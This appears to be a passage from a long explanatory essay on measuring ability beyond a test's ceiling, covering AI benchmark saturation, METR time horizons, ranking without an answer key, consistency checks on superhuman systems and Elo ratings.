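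Adaptive testing gives each test-taker fewer items that are too easy or too hard. After each answer, a computer updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and chooses the item that provides the most information at that level. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, where a safe answer counts as right and "ability" means the tendency to respond safely. On every benchmark where their method reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, it needed at least 80% fewer responses.

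An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank, so it shortens testing without raising the ceiling. Spagliardi and colleagues report that their method separates AI models whose scores have saturated. On one 1,000-item benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. A model that scores 95.7% fails 43 items and one that scores 99.9% fails one, so the raw scores already show a clear difference. A model that fails one item is still hard to distinguish from one that fails two on either scale.

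Schools can also borrow harder items from tests for older pupils, which is called above-level testing. In 1972 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, began giving the mathematics part of the SAT to children of about 12 and 13 who had scored in the top few per cent on tests for their age. Their scores had bunched near the ceiling of those tests but spread widely on the SAT, which runs from 200 to 800. Only about one child in 10,000 can reach 700 before turning 13.

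Above-level testing, such as giving the SAT to 12-year-olds, measures ability instead of extrapolating it, because the test's makers calibrated it on older pupils, many of whom were at least as good at mathematics as these children. The main doubt is whether the questions measure the same thing at both ages. A 17-year-old may answer a question with a method learned in class that a 12-year-old has to invent. A child who has already had algebra lessons may outscore a child who reasons better.

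The method needs an older group that is more able than the children. No such group exists for the most able adults. If an AI system is better than every person at some task, the only possible comparison group is other AI systems.

Test makers can use anchor items to link a series of tests, for example from primary school to university. Each link needs items that are neither trivial for the upper group nor impossible for the lower one. Errors accumulate across the links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.3. If each link also makes the harder test look 0.05 logits too easy, the nine links add a bias of 0.45. These errors distort the measured distance between a schoolchild and a professor, but they don't change the order of two professors who took the same final test.

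### Scores beyond the norm sample

An IQ shows how a person's score compares with those of a norm sample, a group that the publisher chose to represent the population. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 is above 160. The norm sample for the fourth edition of the Wechsler test for children had 2,200 members, and a sample that size has only about a 7% chance of including a child above 160.

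The publisher nevertheless released extended norms in 2008 that raised the highest possible IQ from 160 to 210 by counting marks beyond those needed for the old maximum. The extra marks can show which of two children at the old maximum did better, but the number 210 is an extrapolation. On a bell curve, about one person in nine trillion would have an IQ that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

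Ronald Hoeflin, an American philosopher, designed the Mega Test to identify people at the one-in-a-million level. *Omni* magazine printed the test's 48 very hard verbal, numerical and spatial problems in 1985. Readers worked on them at home with no time limit and could use reference books. More than 3,000 sent in answers. Hoeflin based his norms on the scores they reported from other tests and extended the norms beyond those tests' ceilings.

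Only about one in 300 random samples of 3,000 people would include someone at the one-in-a-million level. The readers were not a random sample, since people who enjoy such puzzles and expect to do well are more likely to reply. The rarity of a high score therefore depends on how able the readers were, which nobody measured directly.

Suppose the readers' IQs followed a bell curve with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 15. The top reader in every thousand would then have an IQ of at least 176, a level that about one person in 5.6 million reaches. If the readers' average was 120, the cutoff would be 166, which about one person in 205,000 reaches. A ten-point error in the assumed average therefore changes the rarity by a factor of 27. In a 1991 review, the psychologist Roger Carlson criticised the test for drawing too much from the weak data of a self-selected sample.

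The Mega Test may still provide some evidence of how very able people rank, because its problems are hard enough to separate people who reach the ceiling of ordinary IQ tests. But scores also depend on persistence, vocabulary and whether people were honest about working alone. Hoeflin wrote the key himself, and some verbal analogies may have a second answer that is just as good. One such item can be enough to rank a person who scores 46 out of 48 above one who scores 45.

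### Perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies the same kind of norm to AI. It reports that two systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0, each scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, under the same official grading as the human contestants. About one American gets a perfect score every two years, from an age group of 4.1 million. Canary Institute therefore treats a perfect score as a one-in-8-million result and converts that to a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

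The conversion has the same weaknesses as the Mega Test's norms. Only six Americans compete each year, and many others might have done as well with the same training, so the rarity of the result doesn't show how rare the ability is. The conversion also assumes that mathematical ability still follows a bell curve more than five standard deviations above the average.

The perfect scores can't rank the two systems and provide only limited evidence about either one. The exam has six problems, so a system with an 89% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score half the time. Few of the problems are extremely hard. Epoch AI combined two existing scales of competition difficulty and rated three of the 2025 exam's problems at 7, two at 8 and one at 9. The combined scale has a level 10, for historically hard problems that are generally unsuitable even for very hard competitions. A test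 for AI systems could use such problems, provided someone has a correct solution or a way to check one.

### How many AI benchmarks are saturated

AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more precisely, requiring that the top models' scores be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that the models have mastered the task.

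Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score and the fifth-best with the standard error of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

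The exact proportion depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, as if a test of 400 items had only 20. If the top five models score between 93% and 95% on that test, the index is 0.93. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.24, which counts as low saturation. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them remained in the same category.

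The index also doesn't test the second condition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. The first results on FrontierMath Erdős, with one model at 3% and four at zero, would give an index of 0.78, although that test leaves plenty of room for stronger models to score higher. A tester who followed the index alone might replace the test with an even harder one.

Benchmark age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, since more items reduce the standard error. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

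### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

When every model scores near 100% on one benchmark and near zero on the next, a tester can try to link the two benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the two-parameter model's curve, but gave a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark instead of each item.

Benchmarks are linked through models that were tested on several of them. If a model scores 88% on one benchmark and 50% on another, and both have a slope of 1, the second is 2 units harder. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results appear.

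The scale lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, but it doesn't add information about the most able ones. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. They put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65 and its o3 at 2.51. Their curve for WinoGrande predicts scores of 93% and 92% for these models. That difference is little help in telling which is better, so the evidence for ranking GPT-5 higher has to come from harder benchmarks.

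A single number also leaves out differences in what models do well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's position. Even splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. These choices matter at the top of the ranking, where the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

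The index measures capability where models get intermediate scores on the hard benchmarks, but it extrapolates when it assigns a difficulty to a benchmark on which hardly any model does well. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Their forecasts extrapolate further, extending the past trend in capability by three years.

### Difficulty in human working time

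METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human working time rises:

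log-odds of success = α − β log₂(human time)

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon does not mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A model with a 4-hour horizon would solve 12% of the 30-hour tasks, so the suite would include many tasks that it fails. A model with a 64-hour horizon would solve 68% of them. Because its horizon is longer than any task in the suite, METR could estimate it only by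 extending the curve past 30 hours.

METR had trouble measuring the most capable AI models in 2026, even though it had just increased its number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical method had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

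The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR lacked valid measurements for 29% of its 228 tasks and used experts' estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

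Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly linear relationship elsewhere continues for tasks longer than 30 hours.

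The order of the models is more reliable than their estimated horizons in hours. If all the models' curves have the same slope, converting ability into hours can't change their order, as long as longer tasks are harder on average. An error in the conversion then changes only the gaps between models. METR's original method gives each model its own slope, so the order of two models can differ between the 50% and 80% horizons.

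METR published results from a new set of tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the best models' time horizons at about a working week. The longer tasks should allow the test to measure more capable models, but the measured horizons will be only as accurate as the estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR's own report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

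Human working time also can't measure the difficulty of a task that no person can complete, so a model's success on such a task can't be placed on this scale. Adding longer tasks doesn't remove this limit, because even a task that would take a team of experts a year has a human completion time, whether or not anyone has measured it.

AI systems might help by designing harder tests. However, Newsroom America reports that when METR gave models the task of designing AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

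### Predicting harder results from easy tasks

Two models that solve the same easy item may solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these differences predict how well models will do on harder items. The study treated an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. It then predicted new models' ability on the remaining, harder items using only their correct solutions to the saturated ones.

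The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two models' solutions. The method used earlier models with known abilities to convert these comparisons into ability estimates. Across 16 new models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that did not use the solutions. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability.

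This 5.3-fold improvement looks better than it is, because the baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. New models are usually better than old ones, so a baseline that allowed for ordinary progress would have been harder to beat. In separate tests of each field, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The method also failed in early 2025 on the first reasoning models, which, unlike earlier models, work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better at mathematics, but pairwise judging underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, enough to rank a model below much weaker ones. Hiding their reasoning from the judge only about halved the squared error.

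Predictions of this kind are extrapolations, even when they are accurate. The method's failure on reasoning models could be detected because the study had harder items with known answers. A tester who uses the method because no harder items exist could not check for such a failure.

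## Ranking test-takers without an answer key

Every test described so far depends on a correct answer, a working checker or a trusted grader. Without any of these, agreement among test-takers is still some evidence of ability, because those who know an answer agree on it, while those who guess agree only by chance. A tester can use this agreement to estimate who knows most, but the estimate can be badly wrong when test-takers make the same mistakes.

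### Agreement as evidence of ability

Suppose the teacher gives a true-or-false test and loses the key. Let p_i be the share of items that test-taker i answers correctly. Assume that test-takers make their mistakes independently of one another, and that they are as likely to be wrong when the answer is "true" as when it is "false". Test-takers i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

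m_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Two people who guess agree half the time. Rescaling m so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives a simple product:

c_ij = 2m_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The teacher can count how often each pair agrees, so she knows every c. With a third test-taker k, she can combine three of them so that the abilities of j and k cancel out:

(2p_i − 1)² = c_ij c_ik / c_jk

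Suppose A answers 95% of the items correctly, and B and C answer 60% each.

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 59% | 0.18 |
| A and C | 59% | 0.18 |
| B and C | 52% | 0.04 |

For A, the formula gives 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, so A's accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 60% for B and C. The teacher can therefore tell that A is far more accurate than B and C without being able to answer any of the questions.

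Those are the expected rates of agreement, and the rates on a real test would vary somewhat by chance. With 1,000 items, A agrees with C more often than B does by about 3.5 standard errors, so their order is fairly reliable, but the estimate of 95% is not. An error of one standard error in the agreement between B and C would change the 0.81 to about 0.45 or to almost 4, which is impossible. Adding test-takers makes the estimates steadier, provided they know something about the material. If B and C only guessed, every c would be 0, and A's ability could not be estimated with any number of items.

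### Copying from the same source

Now suppose B and C still get 60% of the items right, but both copied all their answers from the same unreliable textbook. They agree on every item, so their c is 1. Each still agrees with A 59% of the time. The formula now gives 0.18 × 0.18 / 1 for A, which corresponds to an accuracy of 59%, and it gives B and C an accuracy of 100%. The textbook has in effect become the answer key, so A's estimated accuracy is just the rate at which A agrees with it.

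Much less copying can change the order. If B and C copy a random 15% of their answers from a common source and work out the rest independently, they agree about 59% of the time, and A's lead disappears.

A fourth test-taker can expose the problem. Suppose D also gets 60% right but has never seen the textbook. A's accuracy is 59% when calculated from B and C but 95% when calculated from B and D, so the teacher knows that an assumption is wrong. But if D used the textbook too, every combination gives 59% for A and 100% for the others, so the results are consistent even though they rank the most accurate test-taker last.

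This matters for AI systems because they often share mistakes, as Kim and colleagues showed. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared errors at least 3.5 times as often as expected by chance.

### Two solutions for every set of answers

The square root of 0.81 can be either 0.9 or −0.9, and −0.9 would mean that A is right only 5% of the time. If everyone reversed all their answers, the rates of agreement would stay the same. Responses alone therefore can't distinguish a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong by the same margin.

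Testers usually choose the solution in which most test-takers do better than chance. This is sensible for ordinary items but not for ones that mislead most people. Suppose B and C fall for trick questions and get only 40% right, while A still gets 95%. A then agrees with each of them 41% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. These agreement rates fit either 95% accuracy for A and 40% for B and C, or 5% for A and 60% for B and C. Testers following the usual rule would choose the second solution, which ranks the best test-taker last.

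A few items with trusted answers are enough to choose between the solutions. Test-taker A has a 95% chance of getting such an item right under one solution and a 5% chance under the other, so a single right answer favours the first solution by 19 to 1.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists turned this kind of reasoning into a practical method in the 1980s, since they often ask questions about a culture without knowing the answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that an informant knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses. On true-or-false items, D equals 2p − 1, so it is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B and C. Their method, now called cultural consensus theory, estimates everyone's D from all the pairs at once and then uses the estimates to work out the key.

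Each informant's vote on an item has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the informant is right and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight is 2.94 for A, who is right 95% of the time, and 0.41 for B, who is right 60% of the time. A can therefore outvote seven people like B, but not eight.

Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, tested the method on simulated data with ten informants and 50 questions. The average estimates of D were within 0.02 of the true values, and they varied little more than estimates made with the key would have. If the assumptions hold, then, not having the key reduces precision very little. But the simulated informants were always in two groups of five, and all of them were right at least 75% of the time, so the simulations did not include one expert among weak test-takers.

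The method has also done well on real tests with known keys. Romney and colleagues gave 41 undergraduates 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They reconstructed the key accurately from the responses, and their estimates of the students' knowledge correlated highly with estimates based on the real key. The method needs fewer test-takers when they know more. Batchelder and Romney calculate that settling 95% of the questions with 95% confidence takes 17 test-takers who are right 75% of the time, but only four who are right 95% of the time.

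The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that informants answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard. Testers can partly check these assumptions by seeing whether one number per informant explains how often informants agree. When Batchelder and Romney divided students from the general-knowledge test into ten groups of four, eight groups passed this check. But the check can miss violations, because a group whose weak members had all used the same textbook would also pass.

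Shared error is less of a problem for anthropologists, because they often want to know what a group believes. In a study that Romney and colleagues cite, James Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The correct name for a plant is whatever knowledgeable Aguaruna call it, so agreement is part of what makes an answer right, unlike in mathematics or medicine, where everyone can agree on a wrong answer.

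### Different kinds of error

Some test-takers make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this for medical records, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Its model gives each clinician a separate error rate for every combination of true and recorded answer.

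Suppose two doctors judge whether patients are fit for surgery. Dr X calls 95% of the unfit patients unfit, but also 30% of the fit ones. Dr Y calls 70% of the unfit patients unfit, but only 2% of the fit ones. When Y says that a patient is unfit, the odds that the patient is unfit rise by a factor of 35, compared with about 3 for X. But when X says that a patient is fit, the odds that the patient is unfit fall by a factor of 14, compared with about 3 for Y. A single weight for each doctor could not express that Y's judgment is stronger evidence when the verdict is "unfit" and X's is stronger when it is "fit".

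The calculation begins with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the one most doctors gave. It estimates each doctor's error rates from those answers, uses the rates to revise the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the values settle. This is an EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. It finds values that fit the model well, but if most of the doctors learned the same wrong rule, the best-fitting answers will probably follow that rule.

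### Items that only one test-taker can solve

These models also assume that all items are equally difficult. When they aren't, the estimates can be especially wrong for an exceptional test-taker. Suppose half the items are easy and everyone gets them right. On the hard half, B and C can only guess, while A is right 90% of the time. A's overall accuracy is 95% and theirs is 75%. A guess matches another test-taker's answer half the time, whether or not that answer is right, so every pair agrees on all the easy items and half of the hard ones. The formula therefore estimates an accuracy of about 85% for all three.

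A gets no credit for knowing what nobody else knows. A more complicated model can't fix this, because A's responses to the hard items would look the same if A were guessing too. Only another test-taker who can solve some of those items would help. If A and E are each right on 90% of the hard items and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of them. The tester would then know that A and E share something, which could be knowledge or a common source.

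Unsupervised item response theory estimates the answer key while accounting for the difficulty of each item. Batchelder and Romney proposed adding an easiness value for each item, based on the Rasch model, and Karabatsos and Batchelder (2003) later applied Bayesian estimation to such tests in *Markov chain estimation for test theory without an answer key*. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tried the one-, two- and three-parameter models on six sets of labels from human crowd workers, who had done tasks such as naming animals in photographs or the genre of a piece of music. The calculation starts with the majority's answers, uses them to estimate the workers' abilities and the items' properties, revises the answers using those estimates, and repeats.

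Wullschleger and colleagues also fitted the same models with the true answers. On five of the six datasets, the abilities estimated without the key correlated strongly with those estimated with it. The exception was an image dataset with only about three labels per image. Difficulty was harder to recover than ability, and the lower limit for guessing was the hardest.

Item response models were best at finding the right answers on four of the datasets, but only by small margins. The scores are F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1. On photographs of easily confused animals, a majority vote scored 0.812, Dawid and Skene's method 0.843 and the best item response model 0.846. Weighting the workers helped more on the music genres, where the average worker was right 73% of the time and the majority only 70%. The majority vote scored 0.69 on these, and most of the weighted methods scored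 about 0.79.

These results are good evidence that a tester can rank ordinary crowd workers without an answer key. They are weaker evidence about a test-taker who surpasses everyone else, since the correlation across all the workers can be high even if the ranking is wrong at the very top. Wullschleger and colleagues also tested the methods with up to half of the workers answering at random. The methods worked well with a few such workers, but this did not test copying, because random answers are independent. The researchers warn that the models could underestimate the ability of people who hold valid minority views.

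### Consistency within one test-taker

Another approach is to compare a test-taker's answers with one another instead of with other people's. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise of this kind in the early 2000s. They called it the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, partly after the statistician William Cochran, who had suggested the underlying ratio in 1943. An expert should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case seen twice:

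index = variation between different cases / variation between repeated ratings of the same case

Suppose two doctors each rate the severity of three patients' illness twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor P | 20, 24 | 50, 54 | 80, 84 | 225 |
| Doctor Q | 40, 60 | 45, 65 | 50, 70 | 0.25 |

P looks much more expert, and the comparison didn't require knowing how ill the patients were. A doctor who always answered 50 would get no credit, because the ratings would not vary between patients. But a doctor who rated patients by their height would do very well, since height varies between patients and hardly changes between visits. The index also fails for a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input, because its repeated ratings don't vary.

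Boster found some support for treating consistency as a sign of knowledge. The Aguaruna informants who agreed most with the others also repeated their own answers most often in a second test. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on AI models, using questions from professional finance exams and calculations from financial tables. They varied each question in ways such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. From their counts, about 34% of the answers with low consistency were wrong, compared with 6% of those with high consistency.

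Consistency is useful evidence about whether an answer is correct, but checking for it misses most errors. Because the models were so consistent overall, 60% of the wrong answers were in the high-consistency group. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

### Logical checks on superhuman systems

Asking related questions is a stricter test of consistency than repeating one question. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. At least one forecast must be wrong, since a team has to get past the group stage to win, but the check doesn't show which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such checks to find errors in systems that people can't grade directly.

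Fluri and colleagues checked Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, for conflicting evaluations. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the program's evaluation shouldn't change either. They generated 200,000 such positions, and in 0.09% of them the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In another position, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then lowered the chance to 0% once Black had played it. A beginner can see that these evaluations conflict without being able to evaluate the positions.

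They also tested language models on legal decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a suspect bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Finding errors is easier than ranking the systems that make them. Leela became more consistent when it searched more positions before answering, and GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all four forecasting checks. But Fluri and colleagues compared chess programs of different designs and concluded that consistency does not necessarily correspond to standard measures of performance. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) likewise found that larger language models are not always more consistent, and cautions that this does not mean they are worse at reasoning overall.

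*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. It measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, a gambler can sell it two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the first party wins and the other paying $1 if the second wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

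They compared this measure with the squared-distance penalty for forecasts whose outcomes were already known. Averaged over ten kinds of check, it had a correlation of 0.62 with the penalty on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. The best single check, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, was whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equals the chance that both happen. The check on whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

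Some checks are better than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and it passes the check on rewording. But it fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. Even a forecaster that passes every check may be inaccurate, because its probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

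The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from a few 2024 models, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both. Adjusting forecasts to make them more consistent improved their results on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably make them more accurate. A ranking by consistency would therefore lose much of its value once developers trained their systems to pass the checks.

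### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards people for reports that help predict what others will report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for information that nobody can verify, such as product reviews.

Suppose half of a set of proofs are correct, and two reviewers each judge 80% of them correctly, making independent mistakes. If one reviewer thinks a proof is correct, there is a 68% chance that the other does too. So when a reviewer reports "correct", the tester forecasts a 68% chance that the other reviewer will say "correct", and when a reviewer reports "wrong", the tester forecasts a 32% chance. The reviewer then receives the squared-distance penalty on that forecast. If the other reviewer is honest, the average penalty is lower for an honest report (0.22) than for a dishonest one (0.35).

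But if both reviewers say "correct" every time without reading the proofs, each gets a penalty of only 0.10. Later versions of the method prevent this by taking the rate at which two reviewers agree on the same proof and subtracting the rate at which their answers to different proofs agree. Reviewers who always say "correct" have a rate of 100% in both cases, so they score zero. The honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same proof and 50% of the time on different proofs, so they score 18 points.

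This scoring method ranks A, B and C from the true-or-false test correctly if half the answers are "true". A earns 9 points with each of the others, while B and C each average 5.5. But if B and C copy from the same textbook, they earn 50 points with each other and each average 29.5, far ahead of A. The method can help discourage careless answers, but it doesn't distinguish shared knowledge from shared mistakes.

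In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a related method that gives a knowledgeable minority a better chance of overriding a mistaken majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the tester chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 90% of people will say yes, while 35% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is 17%, but the actual share is 35%, so the tester correctly chooses "no".

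The method relies on an understanding of the mistakes that others will make, which an able test-taker may have. A test-taker who gives the right answers could rank high even if most of the others disagree. But one expert is not enough. If one person in 100 says no and the other 99 expect 10% to say no, "no" is less popular than predicted, so the method counts the expert's answer as wrong.

People with false beliefs may also know that they are in the minority. If 8% of a group deny that astronauts landed on the Moon, and the group's average prediction is that 4% will deny it, the method picks the denial.

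## Ranking by contests between test-takers

Testers can rank chess players by their results against one another, without an answer key. The rules decide who has won, even if every spectator thinks the loser played better. This avoids a problem with rankings based on agreement, which go wrong when many test-takers share a mistake.

### From handwriting to chess ratings

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn comparisons into a scale. Suppose a teacher compares the same two samples of handwriting many times. Thurstone assumed that her impression of each sample would vary a little from one occasion to the next, and that she would prefer whichever looked better at the time. She would therefore often choose the worse sample if the two were close in quality, but hardly ever if they were far apart.

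In the simplest version, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount for every sample. The distance between two samples is then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 × z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the share of judgments for sample 1 below it. If she prefers sample 1 in 76% of the comparisons, z is 0.71 and the distance is 1. The unit is the standard deviation of her impressions of one sample.

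Chess needed a similar calculation for players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first version, in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each player has a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A player with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 in 75% of games. If θ is the natural logarithm of strength, the formula becomes

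P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the Rasch model with an opponent's ability in place of an item's difficulty. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat each attempt at a problem as a match between the solver and the problem. Conversely, *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software* analyses a chess tournament with a program written for tests. The simplest version of Thurstone's model becomes equivalent to the Rasch model when a logistic curve replaces the bell curve. *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling* credits this result to Andrich in 1978.

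Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, made this kind of model into the rating system that chess still uses. If D is a player's lead in rating points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%, since 10^(−0.5) is 0.316 and 1/1.316 is 0.76. A draw counts as half a win, so this could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Elo originally used Thurstone's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player, which also gives 76%.

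| Lead in Elo points | Lead in logits | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 99% |

After each game, the system multiplies the difference between the actual and the expected score by a constant and adds the result to the player's rating. If the constant is 20, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. A rating that is too high therefore tends to fall, because the player scores less than expected.

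### Chess programs above every human

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2882, in 2014. The best chess programs have ratings above 3500 on lists based on games between programs. No person plays well enough to grade their moves, but anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate.

In a match reported in 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points, but 155 wins to 6 leaves almost no doubt about which was stronger under those conditions. The two ran on different hardware, so the result ranks each program together with its machine.

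Game results are stronger evidence than grades from a weaker program such as Crafty, because a player who wins with a strange move gets the point whether or not anyone can explain why the move was good.

### Pools, cycles and draws

Ratings only measure players relative to others in the same pool. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any predicted result, so a program's 3,500 and a person's 2,800 are only on the same scale if enough games connect programs and people. Such games provide little information when the gap is large. At a gap of 700 points, the person would score fewer than two points in 100 games on average, so the estimate of the gap would depend on a handful of results. Anchor items that are trivial for one group and impossible for the other have the same problem.

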